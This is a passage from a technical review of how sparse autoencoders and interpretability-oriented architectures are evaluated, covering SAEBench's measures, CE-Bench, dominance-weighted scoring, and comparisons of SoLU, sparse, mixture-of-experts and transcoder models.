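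This mixture makes high scores fairly easy to get. If the latent is inactive on all ten random sequences, a judge that always answers no gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71. If a description fits only the two strongest sequences, and the judge therefore rejects the other two active ones, the score is still 0.86. Most of the differences between SAEs must therefore fall between 0.71 and 1.

Both measures of concept detection start from concepts that the researchers chose in advance. Sparse probing tests whether a concept has a latent of its own. For positive sentiment, for example, the benchmark picks the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and other reviews, trains a linear classifier on that latent alone, and measures accuracy on new reviews. It repeats this for 35 yes-or-no tasks, which include professions, languages, programming languages and news topics. The main results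 use one latent per concept, but the benchmark also has versions with two and five.

The other measure, feature absorption, concerns a side effect of training for sparsity. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent by building the S information into the "short" latent and leaving the general one inactive. The general latent is then active on most S words but misses an arbitrary few. Such gaps may barely affect an automated score. For example, a latent for mammals that is never active on pigs still fits the description "mammals" on almost every test passage.

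To measure absorption, the benchmark trains a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations) for each first letter, and finds the SAE's main latents for that letter. On tokens that the probe classifies correctly but the main latents do not fully account for, the score is

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p},$$

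where $a_i$ is a latent's activation, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $p$ the probe's direction. If the main latent contributes 1 unit of the S signal and the "short" latent contributes 3, absorption on that token is 0.75. Other tokens count as 0. SAEBench reports one minus the average, so that higher is better.

The remaining four measures come under feature disentanglement, and all of them intervene on latents.

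Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. Its training biographies contain only male professors and female nurses, so it picks up gender along with profession. The benchmark sets the latents most related to gender to zero (20 of them in the main results) and tests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

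where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before the intervention, $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. A rise from 0.65 to 0.80, when 0.95 was possible, scores 0.5. The test is demanding, because a concept spread over many latents will survive the loss of 20.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. The benchmark trains one probe for each profession or product type, removes the latents most relevant to one class, and measures how much accuracy every probe loses. The score is the average loss for the targeted class minus the average loss for the others. If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2, the contribution is 0.18.

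RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from earlier work, uses the language model's own answers. The benchmark copies selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often other attributes stay the same.

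The unlearning task tests whether an SAE can help remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The benchmark selects latents that are often active on hazardous biology text and rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. It then records the lowest accuracy it can reach on hazardous biology questions while keeping accuracy on unrelated exam questions above 99%. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks, so an SAE with a good result does better than other SAEs but isn't necessarily the best method for the task.

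### Where the measures disagree

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven architectures on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Five were the standard ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs. The other two were Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and P-anneal SAEs, which change the form of the sparsity penalty during training. They trained each architecture at three sizes, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and six levels of sparsity, with target L0 values from 20 to 640. They used the same 500 million tokens in the same order for every SAE.

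The main results are for the largest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK did best on reconstruction, the traditional standard, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. But for L0 between about 40 and 200, Matryoshka came first on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, and first or close to first on sparse probing. It led the other designs by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. Above an L0 of 200, it often had no advantage.

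The likely reason is the nested structure. In an ordinary SAE, extra latents tend to split general concepts into narrow ones. The small inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE have little room for this, so general concepts keep their own latents. Results across dictionary sizes fit this explanation. As SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, automated interpretability and reconstruction generally improved for every architecture, while absorption worsened and most designs did worse on SCR. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR and got only slightly worse on absorption. A researcher would therefore rank larger dictionaries higher by the automated score alone, but usually lower by SCR.

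The best sparsity also differs between measures. A lower L0 often improves automated interpretability scores, while a higher one improves reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores. TPP scores are best above an L0 of 400, but SCR scores show no such pattern, even though the two metrics are closely related. Two architectures therefore have to be compared at several matched L0 values, as the benchmark's guidelines recommend.

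The large margins come from measures other than the automated interpretability score. Karvonen and colleagues note that such scores often fail to distinguish between architectures, and cite an Anthropic comparison in which most SAE variants performed about equally well, though better than the standard ReLU design. Sparse probing results also fell within a narrow range. SAEBench therefore supports the claim that Matryoshka SAEs keep certain known concepts apart better than other SAEs do, but gives much less support to the claim that their latents are easier to describe.

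The effects of training can be mistaken for the effects of architecture. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported in *SAEBench*, the web page for the suite's first release, that ReLU SAEs showed less absorption than newer designs. After the team improved its training recipe for ReLU SAEs, those SAEs showed the most absorption. The researchers believe that a high share of dead latents had produced the earlier result.

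SAEBench's eight measures are not eight independent pieces of evidence. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* compared the SAEBench scores of up to 246 SAEs and found that RAVEL ranked them almost exactly as reconstruction did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. The correlation between TPP and reconstruction was 0.77. The study's explanation is that an intervention can only work if the SAE has captured the relevant information. L0 probably contributes too, since a high L0 raises all three scores. RAVEL and reconstruction can still rank SAEs differently at a fixed L0, as Matryoshka leads on RAVEL despite its weaker reconstruction. Reconstruction and automated interpretability were negatively correlated, at −0.66 overall and −0.88 among the smallest SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the SAEBench measures into a single score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide such trade-offs.

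### Can the suite compare two language models?

All these results compare dictionaries trained on the same language model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that most of their measures were not meant for comparing SAEs trained on different models. This problem is more serious for some measures than others, depending on what they use from the base model.

Loss recovered depends directly on the model's loss, because the ends of its scale are the model's loss with its activations intact and its loss with them set to zero. In the earlier example, an SAE raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.3 and zeroing the activations raised it to 12.0, so the SAE recovered 0.97. In a second model, zeroing might raise the loss only to 6.0, perhaps because later layers can compensate. An SAE that also raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.3 would then recover 0.90, and the lower score would be due to the smaller effect of zeroing,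 not the quality of the SAE.

The automated interpretability score is the easiest of the eight measures to apply when comparing models, because it uses only text and activations and doesn't require a model to have any particular knowledge or skill. But a weaker model may score higher because it has more features for individual words, which are easy to describe, and fewer for abstract ideas. Comparing models with equal loss, as *Sparse Transformer* does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because two models with the same loss may have learned different things.

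An SAE's sparse probing score depends partly on what the model knows. If a model does not clearly represent professions or programming languages, no SAE can recover them from its activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on the full activations, without an SAE, reached 94% accuracy on Pythia-1B and 84% on a copy with random weights. Researchers should at least report an SAE's accuracy next to that of such a probe, so that readers can distinguish information the SAE lost from information missing in the model's activations.

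The absorption measure requires the model to represent spelling. The benchmark leaves out tokens whose first letter the probe gets wrong, so the test would differ between two models. The test words also come from the model's own vocabulary, so they would differ further if the two models split text into tokens differently.

SCR divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible, which adjusts for different starting points but cannot make up for a concept that the model barely represents. If the possible improvement is only 2 percentage points, random variation of 1 point shifts the score by half its range. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the model. The researchers think that a small model represents professions and demographic traits too weakly for the test to work. Alternatively, Matryoshka SAEs may have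 no such advantage on small models, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

TPP has no such adjustment. The team trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on both the trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The SAEs on the trained model did better on most measures, especially sparse probing and SCR, and slightly better on automated interpretability, but the SAEs on the random model scored higher on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues caution that this comparison is misleading because the probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. However, that does not obviously explain why the random model's SAEs scored higher, since a probe that starts lower has less accuracy to lose. Perhaps the probes on the random model rely on a few latents for telltale words, so that removing 20 latents removes most of the information they use, while a trained model spreads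 the same information across more latents. A high TPP score would then partly reflect how little the model had learned.

The RAVEL and unlearning scores depend on the model's factual knowledge and task skill. A model has to know that Paris is in France before researchers can test whether an intervention changes its answer to Japan. RAVEL keeps the 500 entities and 90 question templates on which the model is most accurate, so two models would again get different tests unless the researcher used only the entities and templates selected for both. The unlearning test only uses questions that the model answers correctly regardless of the order of the options. Even with Gemma-2-2B, only one of the existing unlearning test sets was usable, because the model did too poorly on the others.

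Results also vary by layer. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, a public collection from Google, sparse probing improved towards later layers, while unlearning scores fell to nearly zero at the last layer tested, at every dictionary size. Two models with different numbers or kinds of layers have no obvious matching layers to compare.

SAEBench could still help compare two models if they have similar loss and similar accuracy on the underlying tasks, and if the study reports those accuracies and uses the same test items for both. When these conditions are not met, the automated interpretability score is the only SAEBench measure that can be used without major changes to compare models, and it is also one of the measures that differ least between SAE architectures.

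### What CE-Bench's agreement with SAEBench shows

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores SAEs without a language-model judge, because such judges cost money and can give different answers on different runs. The benchmark uses 5,000 pairs of short stories that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote on 1,000 subjects. The two stories in a pair describe opposites, such as a computer that solves every problem and a device that cannot add two numbers.

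For each story, the benchmark averages every latent's activation over all tokens, which gives vectors $V_1$ and $V_2$. The contrastive score is the largest entry of $|V_1 - V_2|$, which belongs to the latent that best separates the two stories. The independence score is the largest entry of $|(V_1 + V_2) - I_{\text{avg}}|$, where $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over the whole dataset. This entry belongs to the latent that responds most unusually to this subject. The benchmark also rescales the entries before taking the maximum, but the paper does not make clear how. The method matters because if the entries of a single vector were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the maximum would always be 1.

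The final score is $C + I - 0.25\,S$, where $C$ and $I$ are the two scores and $S$ is a sparsity term, apparently a form of L0, that penalises SAEs with many active latents. In a test of 36 SAEs from six architectures, all with about 65,000 latents on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, TopK and P-anneal scored highest.

Gulko and colleagues validated their benchmark against SAEBench's interpretability scores, which they call the ground truth. Across 48 SAEs, the two benchmarks agreed on which SAE was better in 77.3% of pairs (guessing would give 50%), and the Spearman correlation was 0.71. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the weight of 0.25 to maximise agreement on these same SAEs. Without the sparsity term, the benchmarks agreed on 70.1% of pairs and the correlation was 0.55. The researchers also chose to use the largest entry partly because averaging over latents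 gave a correlation of 0.58. The paper applies the benchmark to 45 more SAEs, but these have no public SAEBench scores, so the agreement can't be checked on them.

L0 may account for some of the remaining agreement between the two benchmarks. SAEBench's automated score tends to be higher for sparser SAEs, and CE-Bench subtracts a penalty for being less sparse. Two benchmarks that both give higher scores for a low L0 will rank many pairs of SAEs with different sparsity in the same order, even if they rank every pair of architectures at the same L0 in opposite orders. Ranking the SAEs by L0 alone would have been a useful baseline, but the paper compares only formulas that include the two story scores.

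Even perfect agreement would show only that CE-Bench is a substitute for SAEBench's automated score that takes less compute. CE-Bench treats that score as ground truth, but it is GPT-4o mini's accuracy on 14 sequences per latent, which is an indirect measure of interpretability. If the score favours descriptions that are too broad, a benchmark tuned to match it may favour them too. Relying on the score also restricted the choice of SAEs. Gulko and colleagues left out Matryoshka SAEs for lack of ground truth, although SAEBench had identified them as the strongest design. The comparison therefore omits the architecture on which SAEBench's measures disagree most. Gulko and colleagues recommend using CE-Bench as a light filter during development and several measures in the final evaluation.

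### Which latents the average counts

CE-Bench scores an SAE by its most responsive latents, and SAEBench gives each of its 1,000 sampled latents equal weight. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues that equal weighting hides a problem, because a few latents account for much of a dictionary's activity. The study defines the dominance of latent $i$ on token $x$ as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

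If the woodwind latent has an activation of 8 on "clarinet" and three other latents have 6, 4 and 2, its dominance on that token is 8/20, or 0.4. Averaging over tokens gives the latent's mean dominance.

Activation was distributed very unevenly across latents in the study's more than 600 SAEs. The ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on a token, and in some SAEs more than 30%. If all latents in a dictionary of 65,536 contributed equally, ten would supply about 0.015%. In the median SAE, 3.3% of the latents accounted for half of all activation.

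An unweighted average can mislead when a few latents supply much of the activation. Suppose that in dictionary A, the 3.3% of latents that supply half the activation score 0.60 and the rest score 0.80. In dictionary B, the dominant latents score 0.80 and the rest score 0.79. The unweighted averages are 0.793 for A and 0.790 for B, so A looks slightly better. Weighting by activation reverses the ranking, with 0.70 for A and 0.795 for B. A sample of 1,000 latents would contain only about 33 of the dominant ones, too few to affect the unweighted average much.

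The study bases its argument on five requirements for a good dictionary: it should capture all the information in the activations, have no dead latents, use few latents at once, give each latent one meaning, and contain no duplicates. Researchers can measure the first three for the dictionary as a whole. The last two apply to single latents or pairs of latents, so any overall figure depends on a choice of weights, even if nobody states that choice.

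#### How DAME works

The study's alternative, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), sorts an SAE's latents by mean dominance, divides them into quarters and samples 20 from each. A language model, Mistral-7B, receives 20 passages that strongly activate each sampled latent, without the activation values, and describes the latent in at most 15 words. Without this limit, a description could list five unrelated triggers and still predict the latent's activity well, so a polysemantic latent could score as highly as a monosemantic one.

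The scoring task is a ranking. The same model reads the description and three new examples, on which the latent is strongly, moderately and weakly active or silent, and puts them in order. Each latent gets 20 such questions, and its score is the share that the model orders perfectly. Guessing would give one in six, or 16.7%. The method then reports a score for each quarter, or an overall score weighted by mean dominance:

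$$\text{DAME} = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\bar\rho_i}{\sum_j \bar\rho_j},$$

where $s_i$ is a latent's score and $\bar\rho_i$ its mean dominance.

Ranking tests whether a description captures how strongly a feature activates, which detection ignores. The study built 80 artificial features and wrote two descriptions of each, one correct and one that swapped the cases of strong and moderate activation. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A method that predicts the level of activation did so for 67, and yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22. The low yes-or-no results were to be expected, because both descriptions of a feature imply the same yes-or-no predictions. The test confirms that DAME is sensitive to the strength of activation, but it doesn't show that strength is the right thing to test.

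#### What it found

Latents in the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, against 64.1% for the others. The dominant quarter did worse in 65.2% of SAEs. For each architecture, the table shows the dominant quarter's score next to the average of all four quarters. That average, calculated from the study's figures, is roughly what an unweighted evaluation would report.

| Architecture | Most dominant quarter | Average of all quarters | Median L0 |
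|---|---|---|---|
| P-anneal | 67.1% | 69.5% | 292 |
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 65.9% | 49 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 64.6% | 50 |
| TopK | 59.2% | 63.1% | 100 |
| ReLU | 60.5% | 61.3% | 354 |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.5% | 1,383 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.9% | 682 |

TopK scores higher than ReLU and Gated on the overall average but lower than both on the dominant latents. BatchTopK's lead over Gated shrinks from 6.4 percentage points to 0.7. The choice of average can therefore change how architectures rank, at least when the differences are this small.

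The table does not compare designs fairly, however, because each row pools SAEs from different language models and the L0 values differ enormously. The Gated SAEs typically had more active latents than the activation vector has dimensions, so no latent could dominate much. This is the study's explanation for the missing deficit in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and a test on artificial data partly supports it. When sparsity was better controlled, all 15 JumpReLU SAEs showed a significant deficit, but only 3 of 15 Gated ones did.

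Differences in how often latents are active and limits on description length seem unlikely to explain the deficit. It was still 2.1 percentage points when the study matched dominant latents with others that were active about equally often, and it persisted when descriptions could be up to 60 words long. Its size is much less certain because it depends on which models write and judge the descriptions. When the study tried every combination of Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as explainer and judge on the same six SAEs, the average deficit ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 percentage points. The pattern is also weaker on larger language models. For SAEs on three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the dominant quarter did worse in 42–50% of cases, no more often than chance, though on Gemma-2-9B it did worse in 75%.

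For two SAEs with large deficits, of 11.8 and 9.5 percentage points, the study also scored the same latents with a yes-or-no method. The dominant quarter did about as well as the rest, with differences of 0.1 and 0.4 points in its favour, so reweighting that score by dominance would have changed almost nothing. On these two SAEs, then, the deficit depends on the ranking task as well as on the weighting. Dominant latents may have several meanings that the yes-or-no test is too coarse to detect. Alternatively, their descriptions may be adequate for identifying when they are active, but how strongly they activate may be harder to put into words.

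The study measured duplicates without a language-model judge, counting two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Latents in the most dominant quarter had a median of 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In one TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active on 316 tokens, the second on 57, and both on only 7, yet their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely after phrases such as "The committee's primary".

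The SAE splits one direction among several latents that are active in different contexts, which the study calls sharding. Each of the two latents could get an accurate description and a high score. An average over latents, weighted or not, would then count two successes without showing that both latents have nearly the same effect.

Weighting by dominance assumes that a latent's share of the activation reflects its importance. That share can differ from the latent's influence on the model's output, since a large activation may have less effect on later layers than a small one. The study acknowledges that its five requirements do not establish how a latent affects later computation. Dominance is a reasonable guide to which latents a person will see most often when reading an SAE's account of a text, but showing which of them affect the model's output requires an intervention.

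## Experiments that compare architectures by these scores

SAEBench and CE-Bench rank dictionaries trained on the same language model. Other researchers change the language model itself and ask whether its parts become easier to describe. The best-known early attempt used people as judges. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLPs of Anthropic's models with SoLU:

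$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x).$$

SoLU multiplies each entry of a vector by its softmax weight. These weights are positive, add up to 1 and strongly favour the largest entries, so a vector with one strong entry, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This should push the model to represent a concept with one neuron rather than many. SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, but an extra normalisation step restored the performance.

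Three of the authors then judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one to two minutes on each, and called it interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of five neurons that could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the baseline and SoLU models of that size, so roughly half of the gain there may have come from the normalisation, which the researchers had added to improve performance.

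Elhage and colleagues later added a warning to the result. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, particularly when researchers optimise for clean strong activations, and they now think the measure is probably a poor guide for architectural experiments.

In 2023 OpenAI reported a similar result with automated scores. Explanations scored better for models trained with different activation functions, which included a sparse one according to Bills and colleagues. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the size of the improvement.

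Researchers can use these scores to test a new architecture in three ways. They can compare its neurons with those of an ordinary model, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. They can compare its neurons with the latents of an SAE trained on the ordinary model, which tests whether the new architecture makes an SAE unnecessary. Or they can train the same kind of SAE on both models and compare the latents. This last comparison is useful to anyone who plans to use an SAE anyway, because it tests whether the new model's activations are easier to decompose.

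### Sparse neurons against dense neurons

*Sparse Transformer* compares neurons in a sparse model with neurons in dense models, and has better controls than most such work. Its models have five layers and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP in the sparse model has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule sets all but the eight most active to zero on every token. The dense models have the same design without the TopK rule.

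The researchers measured detection accuracy for 100 randomly chosen neurons per model. GPT-4o mini described each neuron from the passages that activated it most strongly, then used that description to classify 20 new passages, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that did not.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
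| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The paper describes the sparse model's result as a 43% improvement over the dense model with the same loss, since 0.866 is 1.43 times 0.605. But guessing would score 0.5, so most of the dense model's 0.605 could be achieved without a description. Above chance, the sparse model scores 0.366 and the dense model 0.105, a ratio of about 3.5. Compared with the dense model of the same width, the ratio is 2.2. The number of correct answers is easier to interpret than either ratio. Out of 20 answers, the sparse model gets about 17 right, compared with about 12 for the dense model with the same loss and 13 for the one with the same width.

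Two baselines were necessary because no single dense model could match the sparse one on both loss and width. Setting most neurons to zero makes prediction harder, so an equally wide dense model has a lower loss. A sparse model can make up for this with more neurons. According to a formula the researchers fitted to 35 models, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 takes about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. The full increase from dense to sparse is larger, since the sparse model has eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss. Each neuron is easier to describe, but a complete account of the model needs eight times as many descriptions, and an average score per neuron doesn't reflect this.

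The intervals make it very unlikely that a lucky choice of neurons produced the sparse model's lead, but they don't account for variation between training runs. All 35 models share one random seed and see the data in the same order, so nobody knows how much the average score would change with another seed. It would have to change a great deal to erase a gap of 0.20. The two wider dense models differ by only 0.06 and their intervals overlap, so the experiment gives little evidence that width alone helps. The researchers scored only four of the 35 models. Scoring the models with 16, 32 and 64 active neurons would show whether interpretability rises steadily with sparsity.

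The choice of test passages leaves a larger gap in the evidence. The researchers sampled active passages in proportion to activation strength, so the test rarely included weak activations. One neuron in the sparse model responds to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful - a rainbow". At about a tenth of its maximum strength, it also responds to "that" in "she heard that her older brother" and to "it" in "Lily didn't like it". The neuron's description covers neither case, but a passage with an activation that weak is about 11 times less likely to be sampled than one near the maximum. Unlike SoLU, TopK sets the losing neurons to exactly zero, so no later step can amplify them, but the weak activations that remain can still be hard to describe.

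The passages in which a neuron is inactive may also favour the sparse model. Its average neuron is active on 0.1% of tokens, so about 97% of 32-token passages would contain no activity. If a dense neuron were active on 20% of tokens, independently for each token, fewer than one passage in 1,000 would contain no activity. Real activations cluster, so passages without activity are more common than that, but for a dense neuron they could still be unusual text. Detection's bias towards rarely active features may therefore explain some of the dense models' low scores.

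A second experiment in the paper supports a real difference between the models. The researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. By their measure of which neurons are active together, each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and time expressions after "upon", which no short description would cover. The experiment shows how squeezing many sparse neurons into few dense ones creates polysemantic neurons, but not that a dense model trained directly on stories contains the same mixture.

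### Mixture-of-experts models on a chess test

The sparse model above is tiny, and very wide MLPs take a lot of compute to train. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get many neurons, with few active at once, using less compute. A mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one wide MLP in which the neurons of the unselected experts are zero. Their MoE-X model makes this layer sparser by using ReLU in the experts, so that many neurons are exactly zero even in a selected expert, and a router that favors the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons. With two of eight experts selected, ReLU cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

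The researchers first tested the design on chess, where they could check what neurons mean without a language-model judge. They trained eight-layer models on the text records of 16 million games. Both scores are based on 768 yes-or-no facts about which piece stands on which square, such as whether there is a white king on e1. Coverage is the average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of the single neuron that best detects each fact. Reconstruction measures how much of the board can be recovered from all the neurons that detect a fact with at least 95% precision.

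| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline (GELU) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, second version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU did worse than the plain baseline on both measures. Monet, a mixture-of-experts design that its creators had presented as monosemantic, also did worse. Switch, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, beat both. Yang and colleagues conclude that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong empirical support.

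The SoLU result does not directly contradict Anthropic's ratings, because the two tests measure different things. Anthropic's judges assessed whether a randomly chosen neuron had a recognisable theme. The chess test checks whether the model has at least one neuron for each fact on a fixed list. A neuron that detected a threatened queen would be easy to describe but might add nothing to the chess scores, and a model could cover the list very well even if most of its neurons were incomprehensible.

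Coverage also favours models with more neurons, because it keeps only the best neuron for each fact. The researchers gave the dense and mixture-of-experts models the same number of active parameters per token, with 4,096 active neurons in each layer. But MoE-X has 16,384 neurons per layer in total, so it has four times as many candidates for the best neuron. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, a dense model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.428 for MoE-X. If the two experiments used comparable settings, extra width helps coverage at least as much as the mixture-of-experts design does.

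Training makes the comparison harder still. MoE-X did not start from random weights. The researchers copied the weights of a trained dense model into it and continued from there, because an expert that handles only a quarter of the tokens learns more slowly. They also trained the alternatives:

| Training | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense model, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
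| MoE-X from random weights | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X from dense weights | 0.428 | 0.840 |

When trained from random weights, MoE-X still had better coverage than the dense model trained for longer, but slightly worse reconstruction. Its large lead in reconstruction therefore depends on the initial weights as well as the architecture. The paper reports no repeated runs for these scores, so small differences, such as MoE-X's 0.004 lead over Switch in coverage, mean very little.

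### A modified model's neurons against an SAE

For ordinary text, Yang and colleagues switched to automated detection scores, comparing the neurons of MoE-X with the latents of an SAE on GPT-2 Small. Llama 3.1 70B described 1,000 random features from each and tested every description on 100 passages where the feature was active and 100 where it was not. The active passages covered the full range of activation strengths. The small version of MoE-X scored about the same as the SAE, and the medium version scored higher.

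The medium version of MoE-X differs from GPT-2 Small in size and depth as well as architecture. It uses 555 million parameters per token, against 124 million, and has 24 layers instead of 12. The researchers took its neurons from layer 16 and the SAE's latents from layer 8. MoE-X's neurons are also inside an MLP, whereas the SAE reads the residual stream after a layer. The comparison does not include an SAE on GPT-2 Medium, which would have been closer to MoE-X in size and depth.

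It is unclear whether the extra size should raise or lower the score. OpenAI found that its automated method worked poorly on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. If the same holds for detection, MoE-X Medium scored higher despite a disadvantage. But a larger model might also learn cleaner concepts. The comparison using the small version found a tie, and this result is easier to interpret because both models have 12 layers and the features come from layer 8 in each.

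A tie in detection is still a good result for MoE-X, because the SAE's reconstructions lose some of what the model computes. Inserting them into GPT-2 Small raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 22.8 to 31.6 on a standard text collection. MoE-X's neurons are parts of the model itself, so describing them leaves out nothing that the layer computes. This experiment is relevant evidence on whether MoE-X can spare researchers the work of training an SAE. To learn how much its architecture improved interpretability, they need the scores of ordinary neurons in a matched model.

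### From neurons to whole experts

Many of the most capable models already use ordinary mixtures of experts, rather than a special design like MoE-X. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) examined whether these models are easier to interpret without any changes. They compared six of them with six dense models on 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and general text, using sparse probes like SAEBench's but applied to neurons and single tokens. Probes using a single neuron often came close to their best possible F1 score on the mixture-of-experts models but did much worse on the dense models.

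The researchers matched most pairs by the number of parameters active on each token. They also compared OLMoE, which has 1 billion active parameters and 7 billion in total, with the dense OLMo-7B from the same family. OLMoE did better there too, so a larger total number of parameters can't explain the whole advantage.

The probes may exaggerate the difference, though, because OLMoE had more chances of a high score. For each concept, the researchers reported the best result anywhere in the model, which meant the best of 1,024 experts in OLMoE (64 in each of 16 layers) but the best of only 32 layers in OLMo-7B.

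The test data also differ. For each expert, the researchers kept only the tokens that the router had sent to it. If most of those tokens are examples of one concept, a probe for that concept can score well without telling examples from non-examples. If 95% were examples, a probe that labeled every token positive would have an F1 score of 0.97. The paper acknowledges that the router has already done some sorting, but describes no step that rebalances the data afterwards. The router may therefore be partly responsible for a neuron appearing "monosemantic".

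Herbst and colleagues used automated scores only for whole experts, which each contain hundreds of neurons or more. They measured an expert's activity on a token by the size of the vector it adds to the residual stream. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote a one-sentence description from 20 strong examples, then judged 10 new examples of the expert's activity and 10 passages on which other experts in the layer were active. Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8.

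One of the failures was an OLMoE expert that responds to the beginnings of many words, including "Answers" and "jungle", but 11 of its 20 examples came from the abbreviation "i.e.". The description covered only abbreviations, and the expert scored 0.46.

According to the paper, scores were higher in models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token, but it compares only three models. Qwen3, with 8 of 128 experts active, scored highest, which could be chance with so few models. The models also differ in developer, size, training data and number of layers, any of which could affect the score. The paper describes ERNIE as a denser model with somewhat lower scores, yet its own list of models shows ERNIE using 6 of 66 experts, a smaller share than OLMoE's 8 of 64. Testing the effect of sparse routing would require training models that differ only in how many experts the router selects.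 The scores also can't show that mixtures of experts are more interpretable than dense models, because the study gave no automated scores to dense models.

The study also tested whether the descriptions predict what an expert does. For 30 OLMoE experts, Gemini wrote new sentences in which the expert should promote a particular word. The expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to that word in its layer, but only eight experts are active at once, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. It would leave out a randomly chosen expert 87.5% of the time, because it skips 56 of the 64 experts on every token. The useful evidence is that the router consistently chose the expert on sentences that fitted its description and seldom on the others.

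### Transcoders against SAEs on the same model

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained SAEs and transcoders on the same MLPs with the same 8 billion tokens of text, number of latents and number of active latents. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

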